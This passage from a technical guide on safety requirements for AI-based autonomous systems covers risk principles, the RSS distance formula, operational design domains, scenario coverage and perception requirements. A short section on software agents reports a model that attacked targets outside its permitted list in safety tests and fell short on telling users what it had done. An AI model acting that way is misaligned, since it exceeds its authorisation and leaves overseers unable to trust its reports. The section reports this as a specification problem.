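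The UN's guidance may not settle the matter either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the driver standard. They may compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviours, or do both, and the guidance would not favour any of these methods. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements in the regulation with no matching assessment provisions, and the reverse. A manufacturer that follows only the assessment provisions could therefore miss part of what the regulation requires.

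### Five ways to decide what is safe enough

Engineers had rules for accepting risk long before automated cars. An invented example shows how far these rules differ. In a city of one million people, 30 die in traffic each year, 20 in cars and 10 on foot or on bicycles. An automated fleet replaces all the cars, and a reliable forecast gives 20 deaths a year, 8 in cars and 12 on foot or on bicycles. A further sensor would prevent two of those 20 deaths and cost £3 million a year. The city values preventing one death at £2 million.

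| Principle | Test | Verdict on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Has the operator taken every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit? | No: the sensor costs £1.5 million per death prevented |
| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB, from the French) | Is the total risk no higher than that of a comparable system in use? | Yes: 20 deaths against 30 |
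| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Does the system cause at most one death per 100,000 people a year? | No: two per 100,000 |
| Positive risk balance | Does the system cause less harm than human drivers? | Yes: a third fewer deaths |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Is the remaining risk acceptable to society in this context? | Open until someone sets criteria |

ALARP, which comes from British safety law, is the only one of the five that explicitly requires the operator to consider the sensor, and it still requires considering such measures after a system has overtaken its predecessor. It does not define when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and it depends on a price for preventing a death. The operator pays for the sensor and usually makes the calculation, while people in the street bear the risk if it is left out. British practice therefore adds an upper limit. The Health and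 Safety Executive's guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable for members of the public. The city's figure of 1 in 50,000 is below this limit, so whether the operator must add the sensor still depends on whether its cost is grossly disproportionate.

French railway engineers developed GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The existing system's record provides a concrete benchmark, and nobody has to put a price on a life. But the developer has to choose the comparable system. If the city already had a good automated fleet, a new fleet would have to match that one rather than human drivers. Judging safety overall also permits trade-offs between groups. In the city, two more pedestrians and cyclists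 die each year while twelve fewer car occupants do, but the total shows only ten fewer deaths.

Positive risk balance has the same weakness if engineers apply it only to totals. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry adopted the idea in 2017, but with a rule that protecting individuals takes precedence over overall benefit. The British draft says that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but it doesn't say whether the 20% increase for the city's pedestrians and cyclists would be disproportionate. Positive risk balance is politically attractive because it rules out making the roads worse. However, the developer has to forecast the result before the fleet has driven enough to measure it.

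MEM, a German railway principle, sets an absolute limit on the risk to each person. It starts from the natural death rate among people aged about 5 to 15, the group least likely to die, which it takes to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000, because a person may be exposed to around 20 such systems. The limit applies even if the new system replaces a more dangerous one. Existing road traffic also fails this test. About 1,600 people die on the roads of Great Britain each year in a population of some 66 million, or 2.4 per 100,000. If the invented city strictly applied MEM, it would reject a fleet that saves ten lives a year. An average over all residents can also hide the higher risk to someone who crosses the busiest street ten times a day.

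The car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding such risk as central to many leading methods of automotive safety. EU law (EUR-Lex) likewise calls for manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. Developers can apply several criteria under this definition, such as separate limits for pedestrians or for severe injuries, so that a good average can't compensate for a bad result in one group.

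The formula does not set any of those limits. *Risk Management Core* (2023) states that acceptance criteria define what counts as unreasonable, and that some risk remains even when a vehicle behaves exactly as specified. When a company writes the criteria and also judges whether it meets them, people outside the company bear much of the risk without choosing the limit. Waymo addresses part of this problem by including counter-arguments in its safety case. The ETSC, a European road safety organisation, wants authorities to set the acceptable levels instead, count serious injuries as well as deaths, and make the standard stricter over time.

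A developer under the British Act or the UN regulation has to compare its system with a careful driver, whichever other principle it prefers. It is sensible to add a limit for the group at greatest risk, because a comparison of totals doesn't protect that group. It is also sensible to add an ALARP argument for precautions the developer decided against. One claim in the resulting case might read: "In each year of service, the fleet injures no more pedestrians and cyclists per million miles than unimpaired human drivers do on the same streets." This specifies the harm, the people who suffer it, the unit, the comparison and the place, and a reviewer can say what result would contradict it. It is useful to check any top-level claim this way, because a claim is still only an intent if nobody on the project can name a result that would contradict it.

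### A formula for a safe distance

"Keep a safe distance" looks like the kind of intent that mathematics could settle. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule gives the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. It considers a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then begins to brake. The gap has to be large enough that the cars don't touch:

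d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² ÷ (2·b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

If both cars travel at 31 m/s (about 70 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 15.5 + 0.4 = 15.9 metres during the response time and reaches 32.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it then takes 32.5² ÷ 8 = 132.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 31² ÷ 16 = 60.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15.9 + 132.0 − 60.1, or about 88 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 88.0 metres and the safe distance to about 44 metres.

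The formula is exact, and a computer can check compliance many times a second, but the vagueness is now in the parameters. Someone has to decide whether to assume the rear car can brake at 4 or 6 m/s², which depends on the tyres, the load and the water on the road. Suppose the developer chooses 6 m/s² and the car follows at 44 metres, but on a wet day it can brake at only 4 m/s² while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car then hits the front car at about 19 m/s (42 mph), even though it kept the distance its software had calculated as safe.

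Choosing the lower value everywhere also reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour at the shorter distance and 1,200 at the longer one. Other drivers may also move into an 88-metre gap, and the automated car then has to fall back again. A short gap mainly benefits people who want to travel quickly, but the occupants of both cars bear the risk.

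The legal standard, Britain's Highway Code, advises a gap of at least two seconds on faster roads in dry conditions and at least double that in the wet, which at 31 m/s is 62 and 124 metres. A car that follows at 44 metres satisfies RSS with the more optimistic braking value but not the Highway Code, and the first of the draft British principles calls for driving in accordance with the Code. In the wet, even 88 metres is too short. A developer who uses the RSS formula as evidence of careful driving has to explain the difference, for example by arguing that the Code allows for a human driver's slower reactions.

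For a set of common driving scenarios, the IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, identifies the minimum set of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. This prevents a developer from silently leaving out a relevant behaviour. But the standard doesn't set the numerical limits or require developers to use RSS or any other particular model. The developer must still establish the rear car's own braking ability, which made the difference between 88 and 44 metres. The 8 m/s² assumed for the front car may also be too low, since a good car on a dry road can brake harder. At 10 m/s², the two distances grow to about 100 and 56 metres.

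RSS also limits what a developer can claim. Its rules define when a car has behaved responsibly, so a car that follows them may still be in a crash that someone else causes. The resulting claim resembles the Law Commissions' driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and it is weaker than a claim that the car avoids every collision a careful driver would avoid. RSS does, however, have a rule that a car should avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The formula also assumes that the position and speed of the front car are known. If a learned detector fails to report that car, the software has no distance to check.

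### From good treatment to a limit on dose changes

In medicine, the comparable phrase is "good treatment". Doctors disagree about what this means for sepsis, as the AI Clinician example showed, so a developer can't simply define it and test for it. But doctors may agree on particular things that treatment must not do. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*, for a model that learned from patient records to recommend doses. They modelled the clinical workflow in which doctors would use the recommendations, then analysed it for hazards and derived safety requirements for the model. One major hazard was a sudden change in the dose of vasopressor.

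The hazard arises when a model considers only the patient's present state and ignores the previous dose. A small change in the measurements can then move the patient into a different state and make the recommended dose jump. Doctors normally raise or lower the dose in steps, since an abrupt change can send blood pressure dangerously high or low. Jia and colleagues turned part of the vague aim of "good treatment" into a limit on the difference between consecutive doses. They changed the design of the model to reduce large jumps, evaluated it against the new requirements, and presented the results in a safety case.

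If the requirement limits the change between successive recommended doses to an illustrative 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, anyone can check it by subtraction. If the model recommends 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.15, the rise of 0.50 and the fall of 0.45 both break the limit. If a doctor rejected the last recommendation, the next one should be close to the dose the patient is actually receiving rather than the rejected one. A patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a large increase at once, so a rigid limit could cause harm. A model that steadily recommends the wrong dose also never breaks the limit. Meeting the requirement is therefore evidence against one hazard, and the assurance case needs other arguments for the rest of "good treatment".

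*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), a later study by Festor, Jia and colleagues, covered more hazards. It defined four hazardous scenarios in sepsis treatment and compared the AI Clinician's recommendations with human clinicians' recorded decisions. The software made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in three scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. After the researchers changed the training reward to discourage hazardous choices, the retrained software was safer by these measures and performed no worse. This shows that engineers can train a model towards requirements of this kind. The study is weaker evidence that the software is safer than doctors, who may have had good reasons for their choices that the records don't contain.

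### Authorised scope for software agents

Developers of software agents, which use a computer to carry out tasks for a person, face a similar problem when they tell an agent to stay "within authorised scope". The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain finds it hard to balance keeping an agent within scope against letting it push through obstacles. Part of the difficulty is vagueness, since a user who asks an agent to fix a program may not have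 considered whether it may install a new tool or contact an outside service. The lack of a written list of permitted systems and actions is a specification insufficiency. Adding one would make it possible to judge many such cases, but would not by itself make the agent comply. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In some of them, the model attacked targets outside its scope even though its instructions said that anything not on the list was off limits. Ignoring an explicit list in this way is a performance insufficiency.

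## Describing an environment that cannot be fully listed

An engineer can list every computer that a software agent is allowed to use, but not every situation that a vehicle might meet on a street. The vehicle's developer instead describes the conditions in which it is allowed to operate, and argues that this description covers everything that matters for safety. If the description leaves out a condition that matters, tests are unlikely to reveal it, because testers usually work from the same description.

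### Writing an operational design domain

For road vehicles, this description is called the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition, from the standard SAE J3016, is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in Rabe, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*). The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy of attributes, such as rainfall or road surface, and a format for writing an ODD with them. The taxonomy is a tree with three main branches, which are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). The standard mainly concerns vehicles of automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only in certain conditions (ISO, 2023).

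For an invented driverless shuttle in a small town, part of the ODD might look like this:

| Branch | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | One 4 km route on asphalt | Roadworks, level crossings |
| Environmental conditions | Rain up to 7.6 mm per hour; air temperature from −5 to 35 °C | Falling snow; fog with visibility under 100 m |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, cyclists, adults and children on foot; own speed up to 13 m/s (29 mph) | Horses; police directing traffic by hand |

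Rabe describes a specification language by Irvine and colleagues that also has conditional statements. The developer could use one to limit the shuttle to 10 m/s whenever rain exceeds 2.5 mm per hour.

The table doesn't list hail, so the developer also needs a rule for unlisted conditions. A restrictive ODD permits only the listed conditions, so the shuttle may not run in hail. A permissive ODD, which *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes as defined by exclusion, permits everything the developer did not exclude. The restrictive form is safer for an assurance case, because forgetting a condition then limits when the shuttle can run instead of extending the claim to that condition unnoticed.

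Two other bodies help developers to apply the ISO standard. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains that the British specification PAS 1883, published in 2020, informed the ISO standard, and that BSI has since turned the specification into a guide to using that standard. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, released version 1.0 of OpenODD, which provides a data model and exchange formats for ODDs and for the current operational domain, meaning the conditions a vehicle is in at the moment. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM asked for machine-readable entries that engineers can measure and verify. "Light rain" meets these requirements only if it is given a figure in millimetres per hour. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, who manages Volkswagen's work on ODDs for commercial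 vehicles, finds the industry not always clear about its terms.

### What a list of conditions leaves out

Suppose it rains on the shuttle's route until four in the morning, and by seven the air has cooled to −2 °C. The road is covered in ice, but every entry in the table permits the shuttle to run, because no rain or snow is falling, visibility is good and the temperature is in range.

A vehicle that brakes as hard as its tyres allow needs a distance of v² ÷ (2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the shuttle takes half a second to react at 13 m/s, it travels another 6.5 metres before it starts braking.

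| Road | μ (typical) | Braking distance | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 12 m | 19 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 22 m | 28 m |
| Icy | 0.1 | 86 m | 93 m |

If the sensors reliably report a person at 30 metres, the shuttle can stop in time on a dry or wet road. On ice, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 7.2 m/s or less. The operational design domain (ODD) includes rain, temperature and speed but does not relate them to stopping distance.

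Adding friction as an attribute only partly solves the problem. If the developer permits friction from 0.1 to 0.8 and speeds up to 13 m/s, the shuttle may still travel at 13 m/s on ice, because separate ranges permit every combination of their values. The shuttle needs a rule that relates the two, such as 0.5v + v² ÷ (2μg) ≤ 30 m. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) warns that convex polytopes, which represent a domain by flat-sided shapes, cannot model nonlinear relations. Plotted against friction, the speed limit here is a curve, so a flat-sided shape can only approximate it. The timing of the rain also matters, and BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time.

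Developers can also record in the ODD how badly the system behaves near a limit. *When and How Severely*, a 2026 paper on driving models that combine vision and language, proposes two figures for each kind of scenario: the level of disturbance at which the error in the planned path first exceeds a budget of 15%, and how often the resulting errors are severe. Overtaking and stop signals had similar thresholds, so an operator who saw only the thresholds would treat them alike, but the errors at stop signals were severe and those in overtaking were mild.

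### From operating context to safe operating concept

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's eight-stage process for whole autonomous systems. The process relates the environment to what the system does in it. Its first three stages cover the operating context, the hazardous scenarios and a safe operating concept. Each stage ends with an argument that goes into the safety case.

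To define the operating context, developers first state which tasks the system performs by itself. They then write an operational domain model, such as a car's operational design domain (ODD), and a set of operating scenarios, which are sequences of actions and events within that domain. Choosing the level of detail is hard. An office robot's model that lists only "doors" does not separate opaque doors from translucent ones, which lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect. A shuttle's model that lists only "people" does not distinguish adults from children. But each distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, so developers should add one only if it changes what the system can detect, what it should do, or how badly someone could get hurt.

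Developers look for hazardous scenarios by breaking each operating scenario into steps and finding the points where the system makes a decision. At each point they combine the true state of the world, the system's belief about it, and the available options. For the shuttle on a cold morning there are two states (icy or not), two beliefs and two options (hold 13 m/s or slow to 7 m/s), which give eight combinations. Holding speed on ice is hazardous whether the software failed to detect the ice or detected it and made the wrong decision. Slowing down on a dry road can also be hazardous, because a driver behind may not expect it. The guidance gives a similar example of a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there.

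The developers always record the result as an operating scenario, a state of the environment, and a decision. In the guidance's medical example, an automatic insulin pump is monitoring a patient, the patient's blood sugar rises, and the pump keeps the infusion rate unchanged. The developers leave out the pump's estimate of the blood sugar, because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause of that decision. This rule is sensible because a team that wrote "the pump misreads the sensor" would improve the sensor and might overlook the case where the pump reads it correctly and still doesn't change the rate.

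The safe operating concept defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for behaviour at the boundary of the whole system. It may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular circumstances. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can still take its passengers to a safe place at low speed. An insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records may have to hold its rate until the connection returns or a clinician acts. To account for ice, the shuttle's developer could write: "If the air is below 3 °C and rain has fallen in the past 12 hours, the shuttle shall travel no faster than 7 m/s." This rule relies on assumptions about friction, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate such assumptions and document them in the case.

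They also accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street in detail. They suggest having experienced people with different backgrounds review the list, and comparing it with field data. Both methods can find missing scenarios, but neither estimates how many are still missing.

### A million combinations

If an ODD has ten attributes with four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Simulating each for one minute would take two years, and an eleventh attribute would make it eight. These combinations leave out the vehicle's behaviour. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with conditions in six layers. Even four settings per layer would give 21 × 4⁶ = 86,016 families of scenarios. The paper also adjusts the pass criteria to the conditions, for example by requiring a longer time to collision when visibility is low.

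Developers have several ways to reduce the number:

| Method | Cases left from 1,048,576 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop three attributes as irrelevant | 4⁷ = 16,384 | An attribute that matters only together with others |
| Split the ODD into five partial domains, with five attributes varying in each | 5 × 4⁵ = 5,120 | Gaps between domains, and the passage from one to another |
| Test every pair of values (pairwise coverage) | Fewer than 30 | Hazards that need three or more conditions |
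| Cover each defined kind of situation (situation coverage) | One or more per kind | Kinds that nobody defined, and variation within a kind |

Dropping attributes safely depends on good judgement. An engineer who works on the shuttle's camera might drop air temperature because the camera performs equally well at −5 and 15 °C, and the analysis would then omit ice. Rabe proposes logical constraints that remove implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a two-lane road on a highway. These constraints need the same care, because a combination that seems implausible, such as a pedestrian on a motorway, can occur when someone gets out of a broken-down car.

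*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses partial operational domains, which are subsets of the ODD that describe specific operating scenarios. Developers can then write requirements for one subset at a time and state exactly where each applies. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the method for choosing the subsets to later work. The choice matters because a shuttle may perform well in a dark underpass and in bright sun, but badly in the two seconds when it drives from one to the other.

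Pairwise coverage comes from conventional software testing. Ten attributes form 45 pairs with 16 value combinations each, or 720 in all. Each test covers 45 of these, so a small set of tests can cover them all. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that relatively few conditions were enough to trigger the software failures it studied, which is the main argument for the method. But the shuttle's hazard requires earlier rain, frost and full speed together. There are 7,680 possible three-value combinations, and 28 tests can cover at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 of them, or 44%. A learned component may also fail on the next image of a combination it passed in testing.

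Situation coverage, which Rob Alexander and colleagues at York proposed in 2015 for testing autonomous robots, measures the percentage of listed kinds of situation that a robot has faced. One kind for the shuttle might be "a cyclist overtakes as the shuttle pulls away from a stop", which is closer to how accidents happen than a list of weather values. But a developer can reach 100% coverage with a poor list, so a reviewer should check the list before the percentage.

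It makes sense to use pairwise tests for broad coverage and to test all combinations of only the few attributes that physics or accident records link to a hazard. For the shuttle, combining rain in the past 12 hours, temperature, speed and gritting would give only 4⁴ = 256 cases.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows them. The aim is to make both hazardous groups, known and unknown, acceptably small. The shuttle's known, non-hazardous scenarios include an adult crossing in daylight. Ice became a known hazardous scenario once someone analysed it, and the developer can now reduce the risk with a speed limit. The developer has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios with road trials, varied simulations and accident reports. Unknown scenarios that aren't hazardous do no harm, but the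 developer cannot tell them apart from the hazardous ones before finding them.

In an assurance case, a scenario counts as "known" only if it appears in the analysis. It is not enough that operators have encountered it on the road, as Uber's operators had in Tempe.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts a number on part of the unknown. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet as

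N₁ ÷ N

where N is the number of observations and N₁ the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Suppose the shuttle makes 2,000 trips in one summer, and an engineer records the most unusual event of each. The events fall into 140 kinds, 12 of which occurred once. The estimate is 12 ÷ 2,000 = 0.6%, or a new kind of event about every 167 trips. To see why, remove one event from the record at random. It would be new to the rest of the record only if its kind occurred once, and that is true of 12 events in 2,000.

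The formula gives the chance of meeting something new, whether or not it is dangerous. The result also depends on how finely the engineer sorts events. If she splits "person on wheels" and similar kinds further, 40 kinds might occur only once, and the estimate for the same summer becomes 2%. Above all, the formula assumes that future trips resemble past ones. If 3% of winter trips involve ice, new kinds of event will at first turn up at least five times as often as the summer's estimate suggests. The estimate will also be too low when a company starts renting out electric scooters. A developer should therefore compute the estimate separately for each season and start again after a known change. Even then, the estimate is better at showing that a search ended too early than that it is complete.

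### Models that relate conditions to one another

A context ontology adds relations to the list of attributes. It can record that a cyclist is a road user, that rain followed by frost produces ice, and that ice lowers friction. A program can then search the permitted ranges for combinations that lead to ice, and would find the shuttle's problem without anyone thinking of that particular morning. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend ontologies for giving each word in a requirement one meaning. But experts have to write and maintain every relation, and any relation they don't think of will be missing. A simple ontology also treats "produces ice" as true or false, although rain and frost produce ice only on some mornings.

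Bayesian networks assign probabilities to the conditions in an environment. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Suppose that it rains on 30% of winter nights, that 20% of mornings are frosty regardless of rain, and that ice forms on half of the mornings when frost follows rain and on no others. A shuttle then meets ice on 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3% of mornings. Once its thermometer shows frost, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. But if ice depended on five conditions with four values each, its table would have 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, and developers have the least data for the rare combinations they most need to know about.

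A network that engineers fit to records can also mislead them when they use it to predict the effect of a change. For example, a council might have records for 1,000 mornings, 100 of them freezing. It gritted the road on 80 of the freezing mornings, and ice formed on 16 of those. Ice also formed on 14 of the 20 freezing mornings without grit. The other 900 mornings were mild, with no grit and no ice. In these records, ice is far more common on gritted mornings (16 of 80, or 20%) than on ungritted ones (14 of 920, or 1.5%). Grit correctly predicts ice because it is a sign of frost, but a council that stopped gritting for this reason would get more ice. If gritted and ungritted freezing mornings were otherwise alike, gritting all 100 would leave about 20 icy mornings, and gritting none would leave about 70.

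Most decisions in an assurance case depend on what would happen if something changed, for example if the shuttle slowed down or a sensor degraded. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes this point about the models that AI systems use to predict their surroundings. Such a model may learn that collisions are more frequent in poor visibility, but assurance often requires knowing how a drop in visibility would itself affect safety.

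Structural causal models are designed to answer that question. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and chance. To find the effect of an action, the engineer replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, such as "speed = 7 m/s", and recalculates every variable that depends on it. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, combine such equations with symbolic constraints and probabilities in one machine-verifiable description of the conditions for safe operation. They intend it to be used for hazard analysis, deriving requirements and checks during operation, so that all three use the same assumptions. For the shuttle, the model could show how rain and frost affect friction, how friction affects stopping distance, and how stopping distance affects whether a collision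 occurs. The engineer could then derive the speed limit from these relationships.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from autonomous driving. Such examples show that engineers can express this kind of analysis, but not that they find more hazards with it than with a careful workshop. The method also requires the most knowledge, because someone has to defend each arrow between cause and effect, and records alone often cannot show which way an arrow points or whether a common cause is missing. Good data on the included variables does not make up for an omitted one. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) states that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses that the model represents.

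For most developers, a full causal model of a street therefore takes more work than it is worth. They can instead build a small model for each major hazard, with perhaps five to ten variables, which forces them to write down the relations that the ODD table left out.

### Requirements that state what may give way

Some uncertainty remains whichever model the developer chooses, and the requirements have to allow for it. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (2009) designed the requirements language RELAX for systems that adapt to changing surroundings. An ordinary requirement might be "The shuttle SHALL leave each stop at the scheduled time." On an icy day, the shuttle could meet this requirement only by driving too fast. In RELAX, the developer can instead write "The shuttle SHALL leave each stop AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO the scheduled time." The developer also records the uncertain property of the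 environment (friction), what the system monitors (temperature, rain and wheel slip), and how the readings relate to friction. The developer keeps "The shuttle SHALL stop before it reaches a person" strict. This puts safety ahead of punctuality in the written requirements, so the software or a hurried operator doesn't have to choose between them later.

RELAX uses fuzzy logic to define phrases such as "as close as possible", so a requirement can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. For a departure time, the developer might assign 1 to leaving exactly on time and lower the degree evenly to 0 at ten minutes late, so that four minutes late counts as 0.6. Somebody has to justify that scale and state the lowest acceptable degree, because without a minimum no result could violate the requirement.

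### The price of a narrow domain

A developer can avoid much of this work by allowing the shuttle to operate in fewer conditions. If each of the ten attributes has two permitted values instead of four, the number of combinations falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024. But if each restriction independently rules out 10% of operating hours, the shuttle can run for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the hours it could before.

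The lost hours also create safety risks that don't appear in the shuttle's own case. On an icy morning, its passengers will walk or drive on the same ice. A narrower domain also makes the shuttle reach its limits more often, and each time it has to recognise this and stop somewhere safe, perhaps with passengers on board. A limit that the weather crosses ten times a day may be worse than a wider one with a lower speed. So the developer should compare excluding a condition with defining a reduced operating domain for it. On ice, the shuttle could keep running at 7 m/s, provided that tests on ice support the friction value used to calculate that speed.

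Developers can reasonably start with a narrow operating domain and widen it as evidence arrives. Each extension needs its own argument because evidence from one set of conditions may not apply to another. For example, a record of driving on dry summer roads provides almost no evidence about driving in frost.

### Signs of a poor domain description

A reviewer can check an ODD without special tools, and a few faults come up again and again.

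- Two engineers give different answers when the reviewer asks whether the vehicle may run in some unlisted condition, such as hail. The ODD then has no agreed rule for omissions.
- Every attribute has its own range, and no statement relates one attribute to another. The reviewer can set each attribute to its worst permitted value and ask what the vehicle would do.
- The ODD contains conditions that nothing on the vehicle and nobody in the control room can observe. "No ice" is an example if the only instrument is a rain sensor.
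- It excludes things that the operator cannot keep away. A rider on a horse may turn into the shuttle's route at any time, so the case needs a safe response to horses even though the ODD excludes them.
- The team dropped attributes or combinations without recording why, or the reason concerns one component only, as with the camera and the temperature.
- The list of scenarios has stayed the same through months of trials. In an open street this more likely means that nobody compares the list with the recordings than that the list was complete from the start.

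## Deriving numerical requirements for a learned component: a lane-centring example

Once a developer has decided where a vehicle may drive, the team training its perception models needs to know how good those models have to be. Shahbeigi and colleagues work this out for a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. They start with a limit on how often the car may leave its lane and derive testable limits on accuracy, recall and precision. Their paper gives enough intermediate figures for a reader to recalculate several steps. The results depend heavily on one assumption about how errors in successive camera frames are related.

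### From leaving the lane to errors in a frame

The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in lanes 3.7 metres wide. It does not overtake. A learned lane detector finds the lane markings in each camera frame. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers by that estimate.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
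| Perception | No more than 143 frames in a row have a lateral position error above 0.66 m; the chance of breaking this limit is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from old markings for no longer than 0.94 s |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected marking, plus limits on misplaced, invented and missed markings |
| Trained model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a limit on the average position error |

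A centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. A perception error of 0.66 metres therefore leaves 0.29 metres for everything else, such as imprecise steering. The paper also allocates 47% of the permitted failure probability to perception, based on published failure data for the components of automated cars. It doesn't show either calculation. The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds imply that the camera takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

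### A template for learned components

Engineers often write requirements to a fixed pattern, such as EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), so that they don't forget a part. Shahbeigi and colleagues use EARS to write a typical requirement for the lane detector: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected lane positions to the tracker. This would be adequate for a component that only passes on a measurement. But a detector that places every marking a metre too far left still meets the requirement, because it outputs the positions it detected. If the engineer adds that the positions must be correct, no trained detector will comply, because all of them make some errors.

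The paper's template extends the pattern used by FRET, a tool designed for writing formal requirements for deterministic components, by adding places for the missing information. The entries here are illustrative.

| Part of the template | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | On a dry motorway in daylight, | Nobody knows which test images count |
| Condition | when both lane markings are visible, | The detector fails for not finding paint that isn't there |
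| Metric | the sideways error of the detected markings | Each tester chooses a different measure |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall not exceed 0.66 m | No error is too large |
| Input number | for more than 143 consecutive frames, | One bad frame counts as much as a long run |
| Probability of failure | with a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, | A single failure breaks the requirement |
| Confidence | at 95% confidence. | A lucky test counts as proof |

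The context can be a partial operational domain, so that a developer can set different limits for rain and sunshine. The last entry, confidence, needs more work. Shahbeigi and colleagues use it to mean both the share of the time a condition must hold and uncertainty about the requirement itself, and they leave the details to a later paper. A developer has to choose one meaning, because 90% confidence allows the condition to fail some of the time only under the first.

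The example also doesn't specify whether the probability applies to an hour of driving or to each stretch of 143 frames, of which there are about 2,500 in an hour. A filled-in template can therefore still be ambiguous.

### Where the error limit comes from

A lane detector can miss a marking (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive). Accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right. Recall is the share of real markings it finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

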